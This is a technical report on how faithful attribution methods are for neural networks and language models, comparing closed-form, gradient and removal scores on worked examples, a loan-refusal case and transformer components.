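# How faithful are closed-form, gradient and perturbation attributions?

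## What does an attribution claim, and what would make it faithful?

An attribution scores how much each input or internal part of a model contributed to one of its outputs. A bank might want scores for the income, age and debts that a model used when it refused a loan. A researcher studying a language model might want them for the words of a prompt, or for a few hundred of the model's internal components. The scores can come from a formula in the model's weights, from gradients, or from removing parts and measuring how the output changes.

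The literature has no settled name for the family of methods that compute attributions from a formula, so this report calls it "closed-form structural attribution", or "closed-form attribution" for short. The label covers any attribution computed by a formula from the weights, stored activations or equations of motion (the rules by which a model with an internal state changes over time), without numerically integrating along a path or rerunning the model with parts removed.

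Attribution methods often disagree. *Attribution Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, a survey by Deng, Pei and colleagues (2025), opens with the heat maps that nine popular methods produce for one photograph of a bird, and the maps differ widely. According to the survey, it is still unresolved which of them reflects what the model did, partly because there is no ground truth to check them against. So we need to define a correct attribution before we can evaluate a method.

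### The parts of a network

A neural network is a function that takes in numbers and outputs numbers. It consists of layers, each of which multiplies its input by a table of weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and usually applies a simple nonlinear function to the result. A common choice is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Activations are the values that the layers produce, and unlike the weights, they change from one input to the next. The gradient of the output with respect to some quantity is the rate at which the output changes as that quantity changes slightly. Backpropagation computes the gradients for every input and activation in one backward sweep through the network.

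*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes transformers, the architecture of most language models, in a way that suits attribution. The input text is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a vector, which is the initial value of a running total called the residual stream. Each later layer takes the total as input and adds a vector to it. Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head assigns a weight to that position and every earlier one, then sums transformed copies of their vectors using those weights. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time. Each of its neurons compares the stream with a pattern, applies a nonlinearity, and adds a vector scaled by the result.

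At the end, a matrix called the unembedding turns the last position's total into one number, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves these probabilities unchanged, so researchers often attribute the difference between two logits, such as "Paris" minus "Rome", rather than a single logit.

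A component is any part of the model that we can score or change on its own, such as a neuron, an attention head, a connection or a learned feature. A learned feature is a direction in the model's activation space found by a separate training procedure.

### Three families of scores

Because the residual stream is a sum, some contributions can be read directly from it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) used this to interpret small transformers in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. They expand the product of layers into a sum in which each term is one path from an input token to the logits. A transformer with no layers is the product of two weight matrices, and that product is a table of how much each token raises the logit of each possible next token.

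For larger models the simplest closed-form score is direct logit attribution. Let $h_c$ be the vector that component $c$ adds to the final stream, and $w_t$ the column of the unembedding for token $t$. Then, counting the original token embedding as one of the components,

$$\text{logit}_t = \sum_c h_c \cdot w_t, \qquad \text{score}_c = h_c \cdot w_t .$$

The logit is not strictly a sum, because before the unembedding the model rescales the stream by a normalisation factor that depends on the whole stream. Attention weights also depend on the input. The usual solution is a frozen model, which holds the attention weights, gates (internal multipliers that let signals through or block them) and normalisation factors at their values on one input, making everything else linear. The additive picture is still in use. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) starts from the same sum and builds a single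 linear graph over a transformer's components.

Gradient methods need a reference point. People who blame an outcome on a cause compare it, at least implicitly, with what would have happened without the cause, as Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) argue in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. The baseline is the value that stands for absence: a black image, say, or a vector of zeros in place of a word. For language models there is no obvious choice, and a set of course notes, Bau Lab's *Week 7*, offers padding tokens, average embeddings and random text as alternatives to zeros, with a warning that the choice can change the scores dramatically. With $x$ for the input and $x'$ for the baseline, the basic gradient score is

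$$\text{score}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x).$$

With a baseline of zero this is "gradient times input". It uses the slope at one point only. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced, replaces that slope with its average along the straight line from baseline to input:

$$\text{score}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)\,d\alpha .$$

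In practice, a computer approximates the integral by a sum over points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues say this takes 20 to 300 calls to the network.

Removal methods skip the calculus and rerun the model:

$$\text{score}_i = f(x) - f(x \text{ with } x_i \text{ set to } x'_i).$$

Removing a component's contribution inside a network this way is called ablation. The replacement can be zero, an average over many inputs, or the component's activation on another input. Activation patching copies in an activation from another input and measures the change in output. In an illustration by Ferrando and colleagues, copying an MLP output from a second prompt flips the model's prediction from "Italy" to "France". They also caution that zeros and random noise can push a network into states it never reaches in normal use. Attribution patching, the counterpart of the gradient formula, multiplies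 the gradient by the change in activation to get a first-order estimate of what activation patching would measure.

Researchers estimate the effect of removing a component, rather than measure it, mostly because measuring takes more computation. Removal needs one run of the model per component, whereas a single backward pass scores all of them, though less reliably, as Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) note in *Matryoshka attribution*. Components can also interact, so a complete account would need a run for every subset of them. Twenty components would already require more than a million runs, and a language model has far more than 20. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) treats measured interventions as the gold standard for locating the cause of a behaviour, and lists the computation they require as their main drawback.

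### A case where everything agrees

For example, the function $f(x_1, x_2) = 2x_1 - x_2 + 1$ outputs 6 at the input $(3, 1)$ and 1 at the baseline $(0, 0)$.

| Method | Score for $x_1$ | Score for $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Formula: weight × change in input | 2 × 3 = 6 | −1 × 1 = −1 |
| Gradient × difference from baseline | 3 × 2 = 6 | 1 × (−1) = −1 |
| Integrated gradients | 3 × (average slope 2) = 6 | 1 × (average slope −1) = −1 |
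| Removal | 6 − f(0, 1) = 6 − 0 = 6 | 6 − f(3, 0) = 6 − 7 = −1 |

The scores add up to 5, which is the output minus the output at the baseline. This property is called completeness. The constant 1 is also present at the baseline, so neither input gets credit for it. Removing both inputs together also lowers the output by 5, so the scores predict the effect of removing both inputs as well as the effect of removing either one.

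That last fact holds only for linear functions. In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) compared gradient times input, integrated gradients, two related backward-pass methods and one-at-a-time removal. They proved that the methods correctly predict the effect of removing every subset of inputs if and only if the model is linear, or behaves linearly on the task. In that case all five give the same scores.

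*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion from axioms. Suppose a method is complete, gives zero to any input that never affects the output, and scores a weighted sum of two models by the same weighted sum of their scores. On a linear function, such a method must return the gradient times the difference from the baseline. On a smooth nonlinear function, its scores can differ from that product, but under a technical condition on how sharply they may react to changes in the model, the difference has a bound that grows with the function's largest second derivative, a measure of its curvature.

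Baselines are the other source of disagreement. If the baseline in the example moves to $(1, 1)$, where the output is 2, every method gives the first input a score of 4 and the second a score of 0, although the function is the same. Neither pair of scores is wrong, since one compares the input with $(0,0)$ and the other with $(1,1)$. When two methods score the same inputs of the same function against the same baseline, any disagreement has to come from nonlinearity.

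Multiplying the gradient by the input's difference from the baseline also changes what an attribution measures. Ancona and colleagues use an investment model in which capital after ten years is $1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$, with \$100,000 in the first investment and \$1,000 in the second. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so the next dollar should go into the second investment, but the first contributes \$105,000 of the final \$115,000. The gradient alone measures sensitivity to small changes, which is reasonable to want but differs from an input's contribution.

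In the linear case the weight is the gradient, which blurs the border between closed-form and gradient methods. Ancona and colleagues found the same overlap in deeper networks. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes shares of the output back from layer to layer by a fixed rule. The version they analysed equals the input times a modified gradient, which replaces the slope at each nonlinearity with the ratio of output to input. For a ReLU the ratio and the slope are equal, so on a network whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs, this version of LRP is the same as gradient times input. Removal is also related to the gradient, since removing one input gives that input times its average slope as it alone moves from zero to its actual value. "Closed-form" therefore describes a way of computing an attribution, and a method from another category may produce the same number.

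### Faithful to what?

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) draws the standard distinction between plausible explanations, which convince people, and faithful ones, which accurately represent the reasoning behind the model's prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would do better with this system because highlighted punctuation would warn them off bad answers, even though the random highlights would not represent the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg also rule out human judgement as a test of faithfulness, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's workings would not have needed the explanation.

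A "reasoning process" is hard to compare with a list of scores. Jacovi and Goldberg found no standard definition of faithfulness in the literature, only tests that rest on assumptions, such as that different parts of the input contribute independently. Six years later, the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as something researchers assess through proxies, whose results can differ between tasks and models.

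From here on, this report defines faithfulness more narrowly, as how well an attribution predicts the effects of stated interventions on the model's output. An intervention is a deliberate change to an input, an activation or a weight, after which the rest of the model runs again. We can measure these effects, so we can test how well an attribution predicts them.

Whether an attribution is faithful depends on the intervention used to test it. On an image of a handwritten zero, Ancona and colleagues blanked out pixels in the order that each method ranked them. The ranking from single-pixel removal changed the output faster at first, but after about 20 pixels the ranking from integrated gradients had the larger effect. Which ranking is more faithful therefore depends on how many pixels are removed. Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. Jacovi and Goldberg call strict faithfulness a "unicorn"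 and would rather ask for which models, tasks and inputs a method is faithful enough to use.

An attribution can be complete without being faithful. In the example above, scores of 2.5 and 2.5 also add up to 5, but they don't predict the effect of either removal. That attribution is obviously poor, but methods that satisfy more axioms can have the same problem. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves that for any method that is both complete and linear in the model, there are pairs of models with identical scores but arbitrarily different responses to a change in the input. A positive score need not mean that raising the input raises the output. These results concern what the axioms guarantee in general. A particular method may still do well on a particular model, which is why the measurements matter.

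A faithful attribution describes only the model, not the world. Consider a model that forecasts rain from umbrella sales. Raising the sales figure raises the forecast, so a high score for umbrella sales is faithful, even though buying umbrellas doesn't cause rain. *FADO* (2026) distinguishes predictive attribution, which identifies the features the model uses, from causal attribution, which identifies the features to manipulate in order to change the outcome itself. Published papers confuse the two. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) collects misreadings from applied work, including the idea that a feature's score is the change in prediction per unit of the feature. In the linear example, the score of $x_1$ is 6, but increasing $x_1$ by one unit adds only 2 to the prediction.

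A related choice is how to fill in a removed feature. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) discusses this choice for Shapley values, which average the effect of removing a feature over all subsets of the other features. Filling in values without regard to the remaining features keeps the scores true to the model. If the values are instead chosen to be likely given the remaining features, the scores can give credit to an input that the model ignores because that input is correlated with one the model uses. Chen and colleagues think the right choice depends on the application. The version true to the model is the relevant one for faithfulness to interventions on a model.

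### Direct effects, total effects and measures of agreement

Inside a network there is one more way for two correct scores to differ. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, treat the network's computation as a causal graph, which they can do with certainty because every connection is known. (They make no claim that the network has learned causes in its training data.) Write $Y$ for the output, $Z$ for the component, $z'$ for its replacement value, and $M$ for all the other components, whose original values are $m$. With "do" marking an intervention,

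$$\text{total effect} = Y(\text{do}(Z = z')) - Y, \qquad \text{direct effect} = Y(\text{do}(Z = z', M = m)) - Y .$$

The total effect lets later components respond to the change. The direct effect keeps them where they were, so it counts only influence that passes through no later component. (Both are "after minus before", the reverse of the removal score above.)

Suppose component A adds 4 to a logit, and a later component B reads A's output and adds minus half of it, for a logit of 2. If A is set to zero and B's output is held fixed, the logit falls by 4. If B is allowed to respond, the logit falls by only 2. Direct logit attribution therefore gives A a score of 4, while ablation gives 2. Both scores are correct, but the first measures only A's direct effect and the second includes its effect through B, so they differ even though the example is linear. In a language model with 7 billion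 parameters, McGrath and colleagues found that the two measures disagreed in most layers, in part because of self-repair, in which later components change in a way that partly makes up for an ablated one.

Once the intervention and the type of effect are fixed, predicted and measured effects can be compared with ordinary statistics. Many studies use a rank correlation, usually Spearman's, which depends only on order. A value of 1 means that the scores and the measured effects put the components in the same order, −1 means the reverse order, and 0 means no consistent relation. Rank correlation can therefore be used for methods with different scales, but it ignores errors in size and sign, since scores of 600 and 5 rank two inputs in the same order as scores of 6 and −1.

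The main alternative is the remove-and-keep test, which removes the top-scored parts, or keeps only those, and measures the change in output. If the scores are any good, removing the top parts should do a lot of damage and keeping them should preserve most of the behaviour. Arora and colleagues use a version that keeps the top $k$ components and gives all the others their activations from a contrasting input. If $L(k)$ is the resulting logit difference and $n$ the number of components, then

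$$\text{Faith}(k) = \frac{L(k) - L(0)}{L(n) - L(0)},$$

averaged over many pairs of inputs. Zero means that the kept parts recover nothing, and 1 means that they recover the full model's behaviour. The value can exceed 1. In the linear example, with the function's output in place of the logit difference and the zero baseline in place of the contrasting input, keeping only $x_1$ gives an output of 7 and a value of (7 − 1)/(6 − 1) = 1.2, because the test has thrown out the one input that was pulling the output down. Arora and colleagues count this as a flaw in averages taken over many values of $k$, where results far above 1 can hide results below it.

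## Why do the methods disagree once a function is nonlinear?

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites a comparison of six attribution methods, applied to the same predictions on four tasks, in which the median Spearman correlation between their explanations was below 0.5. A trained network is too large to show where these disagreements come from, so the two examples below use functions of two inputs. The baseline is (0, 0) unless stated otherwise.

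### Redundancy: either input is enough

Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, illustrate the problem with a tiny network that computes

$$f(x_1, x_2) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2).$$

The output rises with the sum of the inputs until that sum reaches 1, and then stays at 1. It is 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input (1, 1), where the sum is 2 and the function is flat.

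The function is flat there, so both gradients are zero and gradient times input gives 0 and 0. Removing $x_1$ alone leaves a sum of 1 and an unchanged output of 1, so single removal (ablation applied to one input at a time) also gives 0 and 0. A frozen model treats the ReLU as a gate and holds it in its current state, shut. Only the constant 1 remains, so the formula again gives 0 and 0.

Yet removing both inputs lowers the output from 1 to 0. Someone who saw all three methods agree might conclude that neither input matters. The zeros are correct for what the methods measure, which is the effect of a small change or of removing one input while the other stays in place. None of the methods measures the effect of removing both, so their agreement is weak evidence that the inputs don't matter. Language models also have components that back each other up in this way, which complicates ablating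 them one at a time.

Integrated gradients does better because it starts from the baseline. On the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the slope for each input is 1 over the first half and 0 over the second, so each input scores the average, 0.5.

A closed-form method can get the same answer. DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar and colleagues propose, stores activations from runs on both the baseline and the input. At each nonlinearity, it replaces the slope with the change in output divided by the change in input. Here the ReLU's input goes from 1 to −1 and its output from 1 to 0, so the ratio is 0.5 and each input again scores 0.5. The frozen formula failed because it used activations from only one of the two points.

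### The Shapley value

Another way to share the credit is to start at the baseline and switch the inputs to their actual values one at a time. In the redundancy example, whichever input is switched first adds 1 and the other adds nothing. The Shapley value averages each input's contribution over all possible orders, which gives each input 0.5.

For $d$ inputs, let $N$ be the set of all of them and $v(S)$ the output when the inputs in $S$ have their actual values and the rest have their baseline values. Then

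$$\text{score}_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The bracketed term is what input $i$ adds when the inputs in $S$ are already present. The fraction is the probability that exactly those inputs come before $i$ in a random order.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* traces the formula to Lloyd Shapley's 1953 work on dividing the payoff of a cooperative game among its players. Shapley proved that this formula is the only rule that is complete and linear in the function, gives zero to inputs that never change the output, and gives equal scores to interchangeable inputs.

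Computing Shapley values exactly for $d$ inputs takes $2^d$ evaluations of $v$, which is generally impractical above about 20 inputs. The usual remedy is to sample orders of the inputs at random. This gives the right answer on average, but halving the typical error takes four times as many orders. For ensembles of decision trees, the TreeSHAP algorithm uses the trees' structure to compute exact values in a reasonable time.

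### Gating: the output needs both inputs

One nonlinear example is $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$, which equals 6 at (2, 3). Networks contain products like this wherever one signal scales another.

For the function f(x, y) = xy at x = 2 and y = 3, the gradients are 3 and 2, so gradient times input gives 2 × 3 = 6 for x and 3 × 2 = 6 for y. Setting either input to its baseline of zero reduces the output from 6 to 0, so single removal also gives 6 and 6. These scores add up to 12, twice the output. Integrated gradients gives 3 and 3, because the gradients along the straight path from the baseline average half their final values. Shapley values are also 3 and 3, because the first input added contributes 0 and the second contributes 6, and each input's score is its average over the two possible orders.

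Freezing $x_1$ as a gate turns the function into $2x_2$, which is linear, and attributes 0 to $x_1$ and 6 to $x_2$. Freezing $x_2$ instead would reverse these values. The function gives no reason to prefer either choice, although a real network's architecture may suggest which signal is the gate. Some closed-form rules avoid the choice by splitting a product's credit equally, here 3 each.

| Method | Redundancy: $x_1$, $x_2$ | Sum | Product: $x_1$, $x_2$ | Sum |
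|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0, 0 | 0 | 6, 6 | 12 |
| Single removal | 0, 0 | 0 | 6, 6 | 12 |
| Frozen model | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 6 | 6 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 3, 3 | 6 |
| Shapley value | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 3, 3 | 6 |
| Equal split of a product | – | – | 3, 3 | 6 |
| Measured effect of removing both | – | 1 | – | 6 |

Gradient times difference, single removal, integrated gradients and the Shapley value all give the frozen scores of 0 and 6 if the baseline is (2, 0) instead of (0, 0). *Local Additive Feature Attribution* evaluates the same product at (1, 1) and finds that integrated gradients assigns all the credit to $x_2$ when the baseline changes to (1, 0). In this example, freezing a gate amounts to choosing a baseline that has the gate at its frozen value. The frozen model exactly predicts the effect of changing $x_2$ alone, which is 2 units of output per unit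 of input, but it wrongly predicts that changing $x_1$ has no effect.

### Where the interaction goes

One piece of bookkeeping explains both halves of the table. Let $a_1$ be the change in output from switching on $x_1$ alone, starting at the baseline, and $a_2$ the same for $x_2$. The interaction $I$ is whatever part of the total change these two leave unexplained:

$$f(x_1, x_2) - f(0, 0) = a_1 + a_2 + I.$$

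In the redundancy example, $a_1$ and $a_2$ are both 1, and $I$ is −1 because once one input is present, adding the other doesn't change the output. In the product, $a_1$ and $a_2$ are both 0, and $I$ is 6.

Removing $x_1$ from the full input takes away its own effect and the whole interaction as well. The Shapley value charges it for only half of the interaction:

$$\text{removal}_1 = a_1 + I, \qquad \text{Shapley}_1 = a_1 + \tfrac{1}{2} I.$$

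In Deng and colleagues' general version, removing inputs one at a time credits each input with the full effect of every interaction it takes part in, while the Shapley value splits that effect equally among the inputs involved.

The two removal scores therefore add up to $a_1 + a_2 + 2I$, while a complete attribution has to add up to $a_1 + a_2 + I$. Both can hold only if $I$ is zero. Whenever two inputs interact, no attribution can be complete and also match both single removals, and no cleverer method will get around this. (With three or more inputs, positive and negative interactions can cancel in the sum, so the two properties are sometimes compatible by luck.)

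Deng and colleagues favor completeness. They list single removal and gradient times input among the methods that violate principles for allocating interactions, and take this as a sign of limited faithfulness. That seems too harsh on single removal. Its scores of 6 and 6 count the interaction twice, but each is exactly how much the output changes when someone removes that input alone. The scores are wrong only when someone adds them to predict the effect of removing both inputs.

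Completeness doesn't determine how to divide the total, either. Integrated gradients and the Shapley value match in both examples, but they differ on $\min(x_1, x_2)$. Shrikumar and colleagues use this function to show a weakness in the simpler version of DeepLIFT. At (2, 1) the output is 1. Because $x_2$ is the smaller input all along the straight path, integrated gradients assigns it the whole output, giving scores of 0 and 1. The Shapley value gives 0.5 and 0.5, and single removal gives 1 and 1.

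### Too few numbers

With two inputs there are three possible removals: $x_1$, $x_2$, or both. Each input gets one score, and the two scores are added to predict the effect of removing both. They can match all three effects only if the interaction between the inputs is zero. With $d$ inputs there are $2^d - 1$ possible removals but only $d$ scores. Ancona and colleagues give the same intuition for their result on linear models, that one number per input leaves too few degrees of freedom to capture interactions.

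One fix is to report the interaction separately. For the product, $a_1 = 0$, $a_2 = 0$ and $I = 6$ are enough to predict the effect of every removal exactly. Some methods do this, such as Integrated Hessians, which extends integrated gradients to pairs of inputs by integrating second derivatives. But a thousand components make almost half a million pairs, and interactions can involve more than two components.

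How much this matters depends on the trained network. Ancona and colleagues define Sensitivity-$n$, which holds when the scores of any $n$ inputs add up to the change in output from removing them together. Single removal has this property for $n = 1$ by construction, and completeness is the case where $n$ is the total number of inputs. For each $n$, they drew 100 random sets of inputs and correlated the summed scores with the measured changes in output, then averaged the correlations over about a thousand examples per dataset.

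In every experiment, the correlation for single-removal scores fell steadily as $n$ grew. Ancona and colleagues still recommend these scores for finding the few most important inputs, but prefer integrated gradients or DeepLIFT for effects that involve many inputs at once. On a shallow classifier of film reviews, the methods all did almost equally well at nearly every $n$, because the model was close to linear. On Inception V3, a much larger image classifier, the gradient-based methods were poor at predicting even the sign of an effect.

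### Faithful to which intervention?

If no set of scores can predict everything, someone has to decide which predictions matter. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, make that decision an explicit part of the measurement. Their "infidelity" is the average squared gap between the change in output that an attribution predicts and the change that actually occurs, over a distribution of interventions that the user chooses. For the product, the squared gaps are:

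| Scores | Remove $x_1$ | Remove $x_2$ | Remove both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 6 | 0 | 0 | 36 |
| 0, 6 | 36 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, 3 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| 4, 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Scores of 6 and 6 match the effect of each single removal exactly. Any pair that adds up to 6, including 0 and 6, matches the effect of the joint removal exactly. If all three removals count equally, the best scores are 4 and 4, which none of the methods above produces. If the joint removal must be matched exactly and the single removals share the remaining error, the best scores are 3 and 3, the Shapley value.

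Yeh and colleagues prove general versions of most of these cases. Single removal is optimal for removing one input at a time, and the gradient is optimal in the limit of tiny changes to one input. When the only intervention is to move the whole input to the baseline, the optimal attributions are the complete ones. The Shapley value is optimal for removing random subsets under a particular weighting. Each method is the most faithful one possible for some intervention, so calling one "more faithful" means little without specifying the intervention.

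A complete attribution can misrepresent the effect of slightly changing an input, as well as the effect of removing it, even when there is only one input and so no interactions. Take $f(x) = 0.75x^2 - x$ at $x = 1$, with a baseline of 0. The output falls from 0 at the baseline to −0.25, so completeness requires a score of −0.25. But the slope at $x = 1$ is +0.5, so slightly raising the input raises the output. For $x^2 - x$ at the same point, the score is zero although the slope is 1. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* studies functions of this form with a randomly drawn coefficient. It finds that, for a certain range of baselines, the sign of any complete and linear attribution disagrees with the sign of the slope more than a quarter of the time.

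A test can also either remove the important inputs or keep only those. In the redundancy example, $x_1$ alone produces the full output, but removing it changes nothing. In the product, removing $x_1$ eliminates the output, and so does keeping only $x_1$. An explanation that names only $x_1$ therefore does perfectly on the keeping test and fails the removal test in the redundancy example, while the product reverses these results.

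Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that such conflicts extend to rankings. They compare infidelity with two standard criteria, one that deletes the selected inputs and one that keeps only those inputs. Any two of the three criteria can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They conclude that faithfulness is an incomplete requirement until someone specifies which altered inputs to compare, which responses count in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results into one number.

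Their case study is the refused loan. US lenders have to tell a rejected applicant the principal reasons for the decision, and researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing those reasons by their Shapley values, with an approved applicant's profile as the baseline. Shanklin and colleagues point out that these notices are meant both to state the real grounds for a refusal and to help people improve their applications. Suppose an applicant has two debts, either of which is enough for a refusal, as in the redundancy example. The Shapley value assigns half the blame to each debt, which is a fair account of the grounds, but an applicant who pays off only one will be refused again. Single removal gives both debts a score of zero, which correctly shows that paying off either one alone won't help but leaves the notice with no reason for the refusal. A useful notice would have to name both debts and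 say that paying off only one is not enough.

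## What can be computed exactly from weights or from equations of motion?

Trained models are nonlinear as a whole, but many of their parts are linear, and in those parts a formula can give each contribution exactly. For example, a transformer adds up the outputs of its layers, and some recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, update their state by multiplying it by a matrix. In physics, researchers sometimes know the equations that govern a system and can get exact formulas from them. Each formula gives an exact answer to one question, and problems arise when people use it to answer a different one.

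### Splitting a logit among components

The direct logit attribution scores, $h_c \cdot w_t$, add up to the model's actual logit only if the formula also includes the normalisation factor. Many current models use RMSNorm, which divides the final stream by its root mean square, $s$, and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. The gain is a fixed weight, so we can fold it into the unembedding column $w_t$. The stream is the sum of the component vectors $h_c$, which gives

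$$\text{logit}_t = \frac{1}{s}\Bigl(\sum_c h_c\Bigr)\cdot w_t = \sum_c \frac{h_c \cdot w_t}{s}.$$

One run of the model supplies $s$ and every $h_c$, and the split is then exact for that input.

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) applied this to language models with three to four billion parameters. Each line of the prompts pairs a sentence with an arbitrary label, such as "foo" after pleasant sentences and "bar" after complaints, and the model has to label a final sentence. The scores of all the heads and MLPs summed to within 0.05 nats of the answer's logit. Gao and Gao call this an accounting identity that does not test faithfulness. They are right, because the sum would match equally well if the residual stream were divided into arbitrary pieces.

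A head's output is a sum over the positions it attends to, so its score can be split further into one score per source token. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) adds up these token scores over spans of the prompt to find how much of a logit comes directly from each of two sources of text. It ignores normalisation. Leaving out $s$ multiplies every score on a given input by the same number, which preserves the ranking of components on that input but changes averages over inputs with different values of $s$.

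The method also works at earlier points in the network, wherever a later component multiplies the stream by a matrix. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) divides one head's direct effect on a later head's attention scores among learned features. One option it gives for doing this is to use the exact normalisation scale from the original run.

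An exact split can still help show what a component does. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) studies a transformer that fills in Sudoku-like grids. Direct logit attribution showed that some heads lower the logits of digits already present in a particular group of rows or columns. Mean ablation supported this reading. For a head that covers columns 4 to 6, it gave a suppression gap of 1.43 logits on the target and −0.17 on a control.

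### What the split leaves out

The formula treats $s$ as a constant, but removing a component changes $s$ too. Suppose component A adds (3, 0) to the stream and component B adds (0, 4). For simplicity, let normalisation divide the stream by its length, which is 5, and let the logit be the first coordinate. The logit is then 3/5 = 0.6, and direct logit attribution assigns 0.6 to A and 0 to B. Without B, the stream is (3, 0), which normalises to (1, 0), so the logit is 1. Removing B raises the logit by 0.4 even though its attribution is 0, because B made the stream longer and so shrank A's contribution.

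Including the slope of the normalisation step would have captured most of this effect, since gradient times input gives B a score of −0.38. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) starts its derivation from that slope but then replaces it with the identity matrix, which drops the effect. In a stream with hundreds of contributions, a single component should usually change the length much less than B does here.

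The larger omission is every effect that passes through later components. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) compared direct and total effects in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, on multiple-choice questions. It used activation patching to measure the total effects of 45 components with large direct effects (32 heads and 13 MLPs). The total effect tracked the direct effect "only somewhat". The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects. One head had a large total effect, mostly through the later heads that promote the letter of the correct answer.

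Gao and Gao measured how much of the effect of some attention heads reaches the logits directly and how much passes through later components. In Qwen3-4B, about ninety heads in the upper layers attend to the labels of examples that match the final sentence and copy those labels. Gao and Gao replaced the outputs of twenty of these heads with their outputs on a prompt in which one example sentence belonged to the opposite class. With rare words as labels, the correct label's lead over the other label shrank by 1.08 nats. When they also held the inputs of the heads and MLPs in the last six layers at their original values, the lead shrank by 0.39 nats. About a third of the effect therefore reached the logits directly. Direct logit attribution assigns the rest to the later components.

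The proportion differs between models. In Llama-3.2-3B, the same replacement reduced the lead by 0.86 nats, and holding the late layers fixed did not weaken the effect, which was then 1.09 nats. Direct logit attribution would have been a much better guide to these heads in Llama than in Qwen, but this could not have been known from the formula alone.

### What a head attends to and what it copies

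Direct logit attribution needs a run of the model, because the component vectors depend on the prompt. For attention heads, Elhage and colleagues showed how much we can learn from the weights alone. At position $i$, a head adds

$$\sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

to the stream, where $x_j$ is the stream at position $j$, $A_{ij}$ is the attention weight on that position, and $W_V$ and $W_O$ are the head's value and output matrices. In a transformer with one attention layer and no MLPs, $x_j$ is just the embedding of token $j$, a column of the embedding matrix $W_E$. Multiplying through by the unembedding $W_U$ and the head's query and key matrices, $W_Q$ and $W_K$, gives two tables with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary:

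$$\underbrace{W_U W_O W_V W_E}_{\text{what the head copies}} \qquad\qquad \underbrace{W_E^\top W_Q^\top W_K W_E}_{\text{what the head attends to}}$$

Each entry in the copying table is the amount by which full attention to one token raises the logit of another, and each entry in the attention table is the pre-softmax score for one token attending to another. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) uses the same construction on models without MLPs, where the residual stream is only a sum of embeddings and head outputs.

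The tables can predict mistakes. The attention score depends on the source and current tokens, and the copied output depends on the source and next tokens, but no table involves all three. If a single head raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in their one-layer models.

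Eigenvalues can summarize the copying table. An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix only scales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. In a copying table, an eigenvector with a positive eigenvalue is a mixture of tokens that raises its own logits. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model mainly copied. However, a matrix with only positive eigenvalues can still lower some tokens' own logits, so the measure does not prove that a head copies.

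The copying table is exact when the attention weights are held fixed. The attention table is harder to use as an attribution, because the softmax makes the attention on each token depend on the scores of all the others. A token with a score of 5 may receive nearly all of a head's attention or almost none. The tables are also large, with 2.5 billion entries each for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. A zero in one head's table may mean only that another head does the same job, so redundancy is a problem in the weights too.

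With a second layer, $x_j$ contains the outputs of first-layer heads as well as an embedding. Expanding the product gives a term for each head and a term for each pair in which a second-layer head moves information that a first-layer head has already moved. Pairs of heads also appear in the attention scores, and one such pair explains what Elhage and colleagues call induction heads. A first-layer head copies each token's predecessor into that token's position. A second-layer head compares the current token with these copies, so it attends to the token that followed the current token's last occurrence and raises that token's logit.

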